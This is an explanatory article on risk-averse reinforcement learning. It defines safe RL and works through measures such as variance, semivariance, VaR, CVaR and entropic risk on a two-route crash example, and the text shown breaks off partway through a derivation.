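# Risk-averse reinforcement learning: measures of performance that penalise bad outcomes

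## What does a reinforcement learner maximise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to control robots, play games such as Go and train language models. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The same behaviour can earn different totals on different runs, so training usually aims to maximise the average total. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives bad totals more weight than a plain average does, for instance by maximising the mean over the worst 5% of runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

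### Decisions, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the agent's situation, and an action a is one of the options available in that state. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

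*Safe RL*, a summer-school tutorial (Petrik, 2023), uses the example of pest control on a farm. The state is the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to spray and how much, and the transition probabilities describe how the population grows or shrinks. The reward is the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide. One run takes a year, so the agent gets few attempts, and a single crop failure can be catastrophic.

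The return R of a run is its total discounted reward:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at each step. This interpretation is safe only for averages, because a run that stops at random has the same mean return as one with steadily shrinking rewards, but a different spread.

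The return is a random quantity. A pest-control policy run for a thousand seasons will earn different profits from season to season because the weather varies. A policy that sometimes chooses its actions at random adds further randomness. A policy's return distribution gives the probabilities of all the returns it can produce. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) made this distribution the main object of study, whereas most earlier work had kept only its mean. Choosing a policy means choosing a return distribution, so the agent's designer needs a rule for ranking distributions.

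### Why the mean is the usual choice

The standard rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected return, E[R], which is the mean of the return distribution. An agent that follows this rule is risk-neutral. Much of the rule's popularity comes from two practical advantages.

The first is that the mean breaks a long problem into one-step problems. Write V(s) for the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

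V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. It says that the best an agent can do from here is the best combination of the reward now and the discounted value of wherever it lands. The agent needs just one number for each possible next state, and it can ignore the rewards it has already collected.

Petrik traces this convenience to three properties of the mean. Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the mean, E[c + X] = c + E[X], so the first reward can be taken outside the mean. Multiplying every return by γ multiplies the mean by γ, so the discount can be taken outside too. The mean of a return also equals the mean of its conditional means, E[X] = E[ E[X | Y] ], so a single number can summarise everything that follows the next state. Among the common risk measures that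 Petrik compares, only the worst case has all three properties.

When the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can solve the Bellman equation iteratively. It starts from any guess at V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ = 0.9, ten rounds leave at most about 35% of the original error.

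The second advantage is that an agent can estimate a mean by averaging samples, even without a model of its environment. It can follow a policy for many runs and average the returns, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. It can also keep a running estimate and move it a small step towards the return after each run. Temporal-difference methods combine the two advantages by moving the estimate of V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after every step.

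### The two-route example

Suppose that a vehicle can reach its destination by two routes. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50, for a crash, with probability 0.05. The long route always returns 6. The expected return of the short route is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 9.5 − 2.5 = 7,

against 6 for the long one. A risk-neutral agent takes the short route and crashes in one run out of twenty. More training would not change this, since the policy is already the best one by the standard objective. The agent would go on taking the short route until the chance of a crash rose above one in fifteen, the point at which the two means are equal.

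Whether that is a mistake depends on the consequences of a crash. An operator who sends a thousand vehicles down the short route collects about 7,000 in total, compared with 6,000 on the long route, but has about fifty crashes. If −50 accounts for all the harm a crash does, and the operator can absorb the losses, the short route is a good choice. It looks much worse to someone who makes the journey once, or who cannot recover from a crash. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) names medical treatment, finance, operations research and transport as fields where expected return fails to capture what users need. Petrik makes the same point with three farming policies whose profits have very different spreads. Each has an expected profit of $1,000 a season, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

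A quantile of the return distribution at level α is a return t such that at least a fraction α of runs do no better than t and at least 1 − α do no worse. On the short route, the 1% quantile is −50 and the 10% quantile is 10. On the long route, every quantile is 6. Crashes make up exactly the worst 5% of runs on the short route, so every number from −50 to 10 is a 5% quantile. Bellemare and colleagues take the lowest such number as the quantile, while Petrik takes the highest when defining value at risk, so two correct formulas can give −50 and 10 for the same route.

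The tail is the worst part of the distribution. All of the worst 5% of short-route runs are crashes, as are half of the worst 10%.

An agent is risk-averse if it will give up some expected return to make bad returns rarer or milder. Here the long route lowers the expected return by 1 and eliminates crashes. How much expected return an agent would give up for such protection depends on its certainty equivalent, the sure return that it ranks equal to a gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, the certainty equivalent of the short route is the mean, 7. For other agents, it can be calculated from a utility function u, which measures how much each return matters to the agent. The certainty equivalent is the sure return whose utility equals the mean of u(R). If losses count double and gains count at face value, the crash has a utility of −100, the mean utility is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and the certainty equivalent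 is also 4.5. An agent takes the long route, which has a sure return of 6, if its certainty equivalent for the short route is below 6, as it is here.

### Chance and ignorance

The discussion so far assumes that the agent has the correct figure for the road, 5%. In practice an agent usually has to estimate such a figure, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. Researchers call randomness within a known environment aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty, and ignorance of the environment itself epistemic uncertainty. On Petrik's farm, the weather is a source of aleatory uncertainty, and the pests' response to a new pesticide is a source of epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a biased coin, where repeated flips narrow down the bias but the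 next flip stays as random as before.

Randomness within an environment and uncertainty about which environment is the true one can look identical on a first journey. Imagine that the short route is one of two kinds, equally likely: a safe kind that never produces a crash, and a dangerous kind that produces a crash in one run out of ten. The chance of a crash on the first run is still 5%, so returns of 10 and −50 are as likely as before. But the expected return is now uncertain too, because it is 10 if the road is safe and 4 if it is dangerous. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the distribution of returns within one environment from the distribution of expected returns across the environments that might be the true one. Experience changes only the second. One crash proves the road dangerous, and thirty runs without a crash lower the probability of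 the dangerous kind from 50% to about 4%. If the road is already known to produce crashes at a rate of 5%, thirty good runs don't change the chance of a crash on the next.

An agent can be averse to one kind of uncertainty and indifferent to the other. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the two attitudes as separate objectives. Aversion to chance applies the utility function to each return and then averages over returns and models. Aversion to ignorance first works out the expected return under each model, applies the utility function to that, and then averages. With losses counting double, the first calculation gives 4.5 for the road of unknown kind, as before. The second gives 7, because neither 10 nor 4 is a loss. The first agent takes the long route and the second takes the short one, with the same utility function and the same beliefs. (An agent that planned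 for the worse of the two models would compare 4 with 6 and take the long route as well.)

The usual return distribution covers only chance. Bellemare and colleagues say that theirs describes the randomness of the agent's interactions, not uncertainty about the environment. A risk measure applied to an estimated distribution therefore also misses whatever the estimate leaves out. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a driving task close to the two-route example. A short route through three hazardous cells does better on average than a long detour but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. The agents had to plan from a fixed dataset, in which the number of observations of each hazardous cell varied from trial to trial.

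An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. A second agent used CVaR, with crash probabilities estimated from the observed frequencies. While the data contained no crashes, it estimated the probability as zero and also took the short route, into the hazard. It switched to the detour only after crashes appeared in the data. A third agent applied CVaR to a range of crash probabilities compatible with the data, and it never crashed, however few observations it had.

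The difficulty does not depend on the task being a small grid. In the two-route example, there is a 36% chance that twenty trial runs on the short route will all avoid a crash. An agent that relies only on those crash-free runs will estimate that the short route always returns 10, and will prefer it to a certain return of 6 however risk-averse the agent is.

### Signs and symbols

Formulas in this field follow opposite conventions that are easy to confuse. From here on, returns are rewards, and higher values are better for both returns and risk measures. The level α is the worst fraction of runs, so α = 0.05 refers to the worst 5%. A positive β in the entropic risk measure −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] means risk aversion.

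Many sources minimise losses instead of maximising rewards. Control theory works with costs, as Murphy notes, and Löhr and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of the highest losses. Setting the loss to −R and negating the result converts such a measure into one to be maximised. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) likewise has a criterion to be minimised, equal to half the variance minus the mean. It is 78.5 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the long route is preferred. Reversing the sign gives −78.5 and 6, and the long route is still preferred because the higher value is now better.

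The level α needs similar care, since some formulas use 0.95 where others use 0.05. Petrik's slides use both conventions for the entropic value at risk, with log α in the definition and log(1 − α) in the algorithm.

Giving β the wrong sign reverses the agent's attitude to risk. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the formula τ log E[exp(R/τ)], which is the entropic measure above with β = −1/τ, so a positive τ makes the agent seek risk. For the short route, τ = 100 (β = −0.01) gives 7.72, which is more than the mean. Changing the sign to β = 0.01 makes the agent risk-averse and gives 5.97, just low enough for the long route to score higher.

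## What makes reinforcement learning safe?

Whether the long route in the two-route example is the safe choice depends on what "safe" means, and researchers have never agreed on that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives a common starting point. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must perform reasonably well, respect safety constraints, or both. The requirement can apply during training, after deployment, or throughout. This definition keeps expected return as the goal and doesn't mention risk aversion.

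García and Fernández divide the methods into those that change the objective and those that keep it but change exploration, the process by which an agent tries actions that don't look best in order to learn about them. They sort the changed objectives into four groups: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and "other". In the risk-sensitive group, a parameter sets how much weight risk gets, as β does in the entropic risk measure. Value at risk and CVaR fall under "other", alongside tools borrowed from finance.

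Defining safe reinforcement learning as risk-averse reinforcement learning needs justification, because the definition covers only part of one branch of the field. Most constrained methods in that branch are risk-neutral.

In an early paper, *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) warned that expected value can be "treacherous" as a criterion and proposed ranking policies by their worst case. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with three states and two policies. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. Policy μ has an expected return and a worst case of 310 + 2γ, so it returns exactly that on every run. A risk-neutral agent picks π, and a worst-case agent picks μ. The cautious choice lowers the expected return by 1 in both this example and the two-route example, but it raises the worst case by 266 in Heger's and by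 56 in the two-route one.

Few people would object to choosing μ in that case. But the worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so it would still pick μ if π had a mean of 10,000 and returned 44 once in a billion runs. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's learning algorithm in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random movements, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger had also proposed a milder rule, which ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen α.

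### Limits on cost and on error

Constrained methods handle safety separately from reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) to each step, and the agent must

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of a run and d is a budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before it has used up its battery. Many algorithms solve such problems by maximising E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and raising the multiplier λ whenever the mean cost exceeds the budget.

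The budget applies to the average cost, so the agent remains risk-neutral about both return and cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example of a policy that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the cost in its worst tenth of runs is four times the budget. The multiplier cannot correct this because it responds only to the mean.

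A chance constraint instead requires the agent to stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such constraints, which are natural for avoiding collisions, are not equivalent to limits on expected cost. Suppose 2% of runs enter a forbidden zone and each of these stays there for 50 steps. The policy meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but it averages 1 unsafe step per run, so it fails a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps.

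The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of such steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes how researchers use this inequality to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly, with a stricter limit on expected cost.

The two kinds of limit coincide when a run can go wrong only once. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses this fact by defining risk as the probability that a run ever enters an error state, such as a crash, which ends the run. A run has a cost of 1 if it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The mean cost therefore equals the probability of an error, and an agent can learn it by much the same methods as expected return. The user sets a threshold ω for this probability,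 and the agent maximises expected return while keeping the risk below ω.

A limit of this kind can lead to different behaviour from risk aversion over returns. Suppose that an operator allows a crash on at most 1% of runs. Always taking the long route satisfies the limit and returns 6. The agent can do better by choosing the short route at random on one run in five. Its chance of a crash is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, and its expected return is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.2. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 would not choose this mixture. The worst 5% of runs under the mixture are the 1% that crash and another 4% that return 6. Their mean return is −5.2, compared with 6 for always taking the long route. The constrained agent uses the full 1% because crashes within the limit carry no extra penalty.

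Safety also depends on how severe errors are. If a scraped bumper and a fatal collision both count as errors, a limit on the probability of error treats them alike. A risk measure distinguishes them if they lead to different returns.

### Other accounts of safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential list of research problems, includes risk-sensitive criteria among six approaches to safe exploration. The other five are learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, exploring only where the agent can recover from any mistake, restricting exploration to actions that a trusted policy could recover from, and asking a human before a potentially unsafe action. At the time, nobody had tested risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, but researchers including Tetteh and Fleming have since done so.

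Simpler engineering sometimes works. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues point out that this approach requires the designers to anticipate every serious failure, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

Later reviews define safety more broadly still. Gu, Yang and colleagues collect five definitions in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

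- protection from danger or injury, the dictionary sense
- control of known dangers down to an acceptable level of risk
- never entering a state that people have labelled unsafe
- acting, reasoning and generalising in line with human wishes
- being able to get back to any state already visited, so that errors are reversible

Risk aversion over returns fits the second definition best. A policy could have an excellent return distribution and still fail any of the last three definitions. Gu and colleagues go on to model safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes the constrained definition as the more common one in recent work.

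Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 for *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. Constrained objectives were the most common approach, used in 18 papers, and no paper used a worst-case objective. The researchers found no general definition of risk in this literature, and proposed their own after listing 178 separate dangers that the papers' agents faced.

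Some of the disagreement is about what "risk-averse" means. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call an algorithm risk-averse if it prefers cost distributions with features that reflect a desire to reduce harm. Their definition includes chance-constrained methods, since one of their examples is minimising average cost subject to a probabilistic constraint. They leave the choice of measure to the application. Using the term in the narrower sense of aversion to bad returns leads to more definite claims, which look doubtful in at least four kinds of case.

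### Harm that the reward does not record

A risk measure is computed from the return distribution, so it cannot reflect anything the return leaves out. Suppose the long route runs beside a river and every vehicle on it leaks a little oil, but the reward omits the leaks. The route still returns 6 every time, so a risk-averse agent prefers it and pollutes more than a risk-neutral agent would.

Sometimes researchers deliberately leave a harm out of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a chemical plant whose return is its yield. If the plant may explode and kill people, they think it inappropriate to combine the explosion and the yield in a single return. They also object that a large negative reward for explosions discourages them but leaves the operator not knowing how likely one still is.

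Defenders of risk aversion can reply that a risk measure need not be applied to reward. Tetteh and Fleming apply CVaR to a separate safety cost, and call a policy tail-safe if the mean cost of its worst 10% of runs is within the budget. This deals with the explosion at the plant by counting it separately from reward, but somebody still has to think of including the oil in the safety cost.

Constrained methods have the same gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with learned models of their environment, notes that satisfying a cost condition doesn't prove that the condition covers every relevant harm. A partial remedy is to measure more than the agent optimises. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping reward, cost and evaluation metrics separate, and reporting collisions and constraint violations alongside total reward. The possibility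 of missing a harm seems to count against any definition that relies on a written list of harms, so it gives little reason to prefer constraints to risk aversion.

### Harm done during training

If the risk measure scores only the finished policy, an agent could crash five hundred times while learning to take the long route and its policy would still get a perfect score. García and Fernández explain that such crashes are hard to avoid because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Similarly, an agent can learn the probability of reaching an error state from experience only by making the error repeatedly.

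The omission is large, because about half of the 178 dangers that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues listed came only from the agent's ignorance. For example, an agent can always avoid a fixed hole in the floor once it knows where the hole is. Most of the harm from such dangers happens during learning.

One reply is to count training as part of the run, so that early crashes lower the agent's return. Another is to let a risk measure steer exploration, which García and Fernández call risk-directed exploration. Both help only if the agent has some warning of danger before it meets it. García and Fernández conclude that no agent can completely avoid bad outcomes in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that agents that explore enough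 to guarantee optimal behaviour eventually are destroyed or incapacitated in environments where destruction is always within reach. They argue that researchers need to define what safe exploration should achieve, since the familiar goals are unsuitable.

Some definitions of safety explicitly cover training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires an agent to satisfy its constraints with probability 1 even while it learns. Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires less prior knowledge. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy in training exceeds its limit by more than a margin that depends on bias in the agent's estimates and shrinks as the agent gathers more runs per update.

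An agent can stay within such a limit and still do a lot of damage. Ten thousand training runs, each with a 1% chance of a collision, produce about a hundred collisions. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid robot and drone in simulation, where collisions break nothing, and then transferred the policies to the real machines without further training. A simulator is a form of outside knowledge, and a risk-averse agent could use one just as well.

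### Harm that is certain

In everyday speech, a harm that is certain to happen isn't a risk. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their definition of "domain risk" requires an action whose outcome varies by chance, so a hole in a fully predictable world doesn't count.

The two-route example could include a third route that always destroys someone's fence and always returns 6.5 after a charge for the fence. The risk-neutral agent would still take the short route, which has a mean return of 7. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 would switch from the long route to the new one, because the new route's CVaR is 6.5 and the long route's is 6. Its risk aversion would not stop it from leaving a harmless route for one that is certain to cause damage.

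The 6.5 already includes the charge. If the charge is right, the new road is the better choice. If it is too low, the fault lies in the reward and would also mislead an expected-return agent. This reply seems correct, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that some harms are wrong whatever the benefit. That person needs a constraint, which easily catches a harm that happens on every run because its probability is 1.

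The reply also works only for some measures. In a grid-world task, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible, so penalising variance would not separate the two. Comparing worst cases would not separate them either, because every policy in that task had the same worst case. CVaR does respond to losses that are certain to happen, if the return records them. For example, a policy that always returns −50 has a CVaR of −50.

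### A limit that must never be crossed

Suppose that the operator wants no crashes at all. If the short route has a crash probability p below 5%, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is

[−50p + 10(0.05 − p)] / 0.05 = 10 − 1200p.

The short route's CVaR exceeds 6 whenever the crash probability p is below one in 300. At one crash in a thousand runs, the CVaR is 8.8, so an agent meant to be cautious still takes the short route. Limits on expected cost and chance constraints with δ above zero don't forbid crashes either.

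Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations of safe reinforcement learning. The one that matches what the operator wants requires the cost to stay below its threshold at every step with probability 1. To meet this requirement, a policy must account for where its actions will lead. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states from which the policy will also remain safe. For example, a vehicle that is still on the road but too close to a cliff edge to brake in time is safe now but will not remain safe.

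If some policy never crosses the limit, a risk-averse agent can be made to avoid every policy that might. This requires lowering α towards 0, which turns CVaR into the worst case, and setting a penalty for crossing the limit that no other reward can offset. In many real tasks, however, every policy might cross the limit, and Geibel and Wysotzki say that avoiding error states completely is impossible in general. The probability-1 constraint then has no solution, and a worst-case agent may treat a crash rate of one in a million the same as one in two. CVaR at a moderate α can still distinguish between these rates, as can a limit on the probability of error.

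Published experiments offer little guidance on very rare disasters. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could estimate a frequency for 143 of their 178 dangers, and each of these had an average probability of at least 1% every time an agent took an action that could trigger it.

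## Which measures penalise bad outcomes?

Most risk measures penalise spread around the mean, penalise losses below a target, average the worst runs, or weight returns so that bad ones dominate. The two-route example is small enough to work out all of them by hand, and the best route depends on the measure.

Variance and shortfall are penalties, so lower is better, and an agent usually maximises the mean minus some multiple of the penalty. VaR, CVaR and the entropic measures are on the same scale as the return, so higher is better. The long route always returns 6, so it scores 6 on each of these measures. An agent that maximises one of them takes the long route whenever the short route scores below 6.

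A third route, the lottery route, helps show what some of the measures leave out. It returns 4 with probability 0.95 and 64 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 7, the same as the short route's, and its returns mirror the short route's around that mean, so the rare outcome lies 57 above the mean instead of 57 below.

### Spread around the mean

Variance is the mean squared distance between the return and its own mean:

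Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²].

On the short route, good runs are 3 above the mean and crashes are 57 below it, so the variance is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 3,249 = 171. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 13.1.

An agent that minimised variance alone would be content with any route whose return never varies, including one that always returns −50. The usual objective is therefore

E[R] − λ Var(R),

where a larger λ means more risk aversion. The short route scores 7 − 171λ, which drops below 6 once λ exceeds 1/171, or about 0.0058.

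That threshold depends on the units of reward. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c². With λ = 0.005, the short route scores 6.145 and the long route 6, so the agent takes the short route. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by ten, the possible returns become 100, −500 and 60. The short route then scores 70 − 85.5 = −15.5 and the long route 60, so the agent switches to the long route even though the roads have not changed.

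Petrik raises the more basic objection that variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. The lottery route also has a variance of 171, so any rule that uses only the mean and the variance must rank it equal to the short route, even though its worst return is 4 and the short route's is −50. The mismatch can be much larger. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, test their agents on a choice between three gambles, one of which follows a Pareto distribution. That gamble pays 3 on average and never less than 1, but very large payments are common enough to make its variance infinite, so its score is minus infinity for any positive λ.

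The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance, divides the mean by the spread instead of subtracting one from the other:

Sharpe ratio = (E[R] − b) / √Var(R).

The benchmark b is usually the return on a risk-free investment. With b = 0, the short route has a ratio of 7/13.1 = 0.54. The long route has no spread, so its ratio is infinite. Rescaling the rewards no longer matters when b = 0, but even a route that always returned 0.01 would beat the short route. The lottery route again ties with the short one at 0.54.

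Some methods use the variance of single-step rewards as a stand-in for the variance of the return. Luo and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a maze where the safe path has fixed rewards and its return therefore never varies. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 increases that path's per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4, so the path looks riskier even though its return is still certain.

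Per-step variance can capture fluctuations within a run that the variance of the return can miss. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) compares a policy whose costs are always 0 with one whose costs alternate between 100 and −100. The long-run average is 0 in both cases and does not vary from run to run, so only per-step variance favours the steady policy. It seems best regarded as a measure of unsteadiness within a run, and an operator who cares about rare bad runs needs a different measure.

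### Losses below a target

Downside measures count only the returns that fall short of a target τ. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two most common are

shortfall = E[(τ − R)₊] and semivariance = E[((τ − R)₊)²].

With a target of 0, only crashes count. The short route has a shortfall of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and a semivariance of 0.05 × 2,500 = 125. Both measures are 0 for the lottery route, which never makes a loss. Squaring penalises one large loss more than several small ones with the same total. For example, a 50% chance of losing 5 also has a shortfall of 2.5, but its semivariance is only 12.5.

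Spooner and Savani, like many authors, set the target for semivariance at the mean, which splits the variance into the parts below and above the mean. The short route's semivariance is 162.45, nearly all of its variance, whereas the lottery route's is 8.55. Spooner and Savani note that Harry Markowitz, the economist whose work made variance the standard measure of risk for investors, thought semivariance more plausible because it counts only adverse deviations.

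An agent that minimised shortfall alone would treat a certain return of 1 and a certain return of 6 as equally good, since neither falls below 0. So shortfall, like variance, is normally subtracted from the mean or kept below a limit. The score E[R] − λE[(0 − R)₊] is 7 − 2.5λ for the short route, and the long route scores higher if λ is above 0.4. With λ = 1, the short route's score is 4.5, the same as the earlier certainty equivalent for an agent that counts losses double, because subtracting each loss a second time doubles it. If semivariance replaces shortfall, the long route scores higher if λ is above 0.008.

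The choice of target can reverse the ranking. If the operator sets τ = 10, the long route falls 4 short on every run, while the short route falls 60 short on one run in twenty, an average shortfall of 3. The shortfall measure then favours the short route, because an ambitious target makes a safe but mediocre return count as a failure. Semivariance still favours the long route here, at 16 compared with 180 for the short one.

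### The worst fraction of runs

Tail measures need no target in units of reward. The user picks a fraction α of runs instead. Value at risk is the return at the boundary of the worst α. In Petrik's form it is

VaR_α(R) = the highest t for which P(R ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.

VaR at 10% is the highest return that the agent reaches or exceeds on at least 90% of runs. The short route returns 10 on 95% of runs, so its VaR at 10% is 10. The long route's VaR at 10% is 6, so an agent that maximises this measure takes the short route, as a risk-neutral agent would.

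VaR at the 10% level would still be 10 if the crash gave a return of −50,000 instead of −50. Petrik illustrates the same weakness with two return distributions that both have a VaR of −8.2 at the 20% level, although one has a much worse tail. VaR can also be very sensitive to α. On the short route, it is 10 at α = 0.05 and −50 at any lower level.

Conditional value at risk averages the whole of the tail instead of reading off its boundary. The worst 10% of short-route runs consist of the 5% that crash and another 5% that return 10, so

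CVaR at 10% = (0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20.

The same calculation works for any α of at least 0.05. The crashes contribute 0.05 × (−50), and good runs make up the remaining α − 0.05:

CVaR_α = [0.05 × (−50) + (α − 0.05) × 10] / α = 10 − 3/α.

This equals −50 at α = 0.05, −2 at α = 0.25, 4 at α = 0.5 and 7, the mean, at α = 1. It reaches 6 at α = 0.75, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the long route for every smaller α. Even mild risk aversion of this kind is therefore enough to avoid the crash. For α below 0.05 the tail contains only crashes, and CVaR stays at −50.

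Calculating CVaR this way requires sorting the returns and finding the boundary first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this step. They stated it for losses, as a minimum. For returns it becomes

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − E[(z − R)₊] / α }.

The formula works because the best z is VaR, the boundary of the tail. When z is so low that no run falls below it, the second term is 0. Raising z slightly increases the first term by the same amount and the deduction by that amount times P(R < z)/α, so the total rises as long as fewer than a fraction α of runs lie below z. When z reaches VaR, the formula subtracts from it the average distance by which the worst runs fall short, which leaves the mean of those runs.

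On the short route with α = 0.1, the expression in braces is z/2 − 25 for z between −50 and 10, and 70 − 9z for higher z. Its maximum is −20, at z = 10, so one calculation gives both CVaR (−20) and VaR (10). At α = 0.05, every z from −50 to 10 gives the maximum, −50. These values of z are exactly the 5% quantiles of the short route, and Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the best values of z always form an interval of this kind. An agent can also replace the mean in the formula with an average over sampled runs, which is one reason CVaR became popular with designers of learning algorithms.

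Many sources give a simpler definition that gives the wrong value for this example. Prashanth and Fu define CVaR as the mean of the outcomes at least as bad as VaR, which for returns is E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)]. On the short route, VaR at 10% is 10, and every run returns 10 or less, so the formula averages over all runs and gives 7. An agent using it would take the short route. Counting only runs strictly below 10 gives −50, which is also wrong.

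The problem is the large lump of probability at 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper assumed the distribution had no such lumps, and their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete outcomes. The correct method takes only as much of the lump as it needs to fill the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting "the atom" of probability at the VaR value, and notes that CVaR is then a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the outcomes beyond it. Here the weights are equal, so CVaR is −20, halfway between 10 and −50.

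When returns follow a normal distribution, tail measures add little information beyond the variance, because VaR and CVaR each equal the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this to show that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same investment portfolio if losses are normal, the confidence level is at least 50% and the required expected return is binding. The short route's returns are far from normal. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a CVaR of about −20 at the 5% level, compared with the true −50, so estimating the tail from the variance would understate the loss by more than half.

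Shrinking α towards 0 leads to the worst case, formally called the essential infimum. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the highest number that the return falls below with probability 0. The worst case is −50 for the short route, 4 for the lottery route and 6 for the long route.

CVaR is also called average value at risk, tail value at risk, superquantile and expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is easily confused with the shortfall below a target. On the short route, the shortfall below the target is 2.5, while CVaR at 10% is −20.

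### Exponential measures

The entropic risk measure has no boundary between the tail and the rest. Every return counts, but bad returns count exponentially more:

Ent_β(R) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)], with β > 0.

It is the certainty equivalent of an agent with the utility function −exp(−βR). The earlier figure of 5.97 for the short route at β = 0.01 comes from

−100 × log(0.95 × e^(−0.1) + 0.05 × e^(0.5)) = −100 × log(0.942) = 5.97.

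At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives −20.5 because crashes contribute more to the mean inside the logarithm. They make up only 5% of the runs, but their share of that mean rises from about 9% at β = 0.01 to 96% at β = 0.1. As β grows, the measure approaches the worst case of −50.

For small β, entropic risk looks like a penalty on variance. The derivation takes three steps. The exponential expands as exp(−βR) = 1 − βR + β²R²/2 − …, so its mean is

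E[exp(−βR)] = 1 − βE[R] + (β²/2) E[R²] − …

Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the logarithm of this mean is

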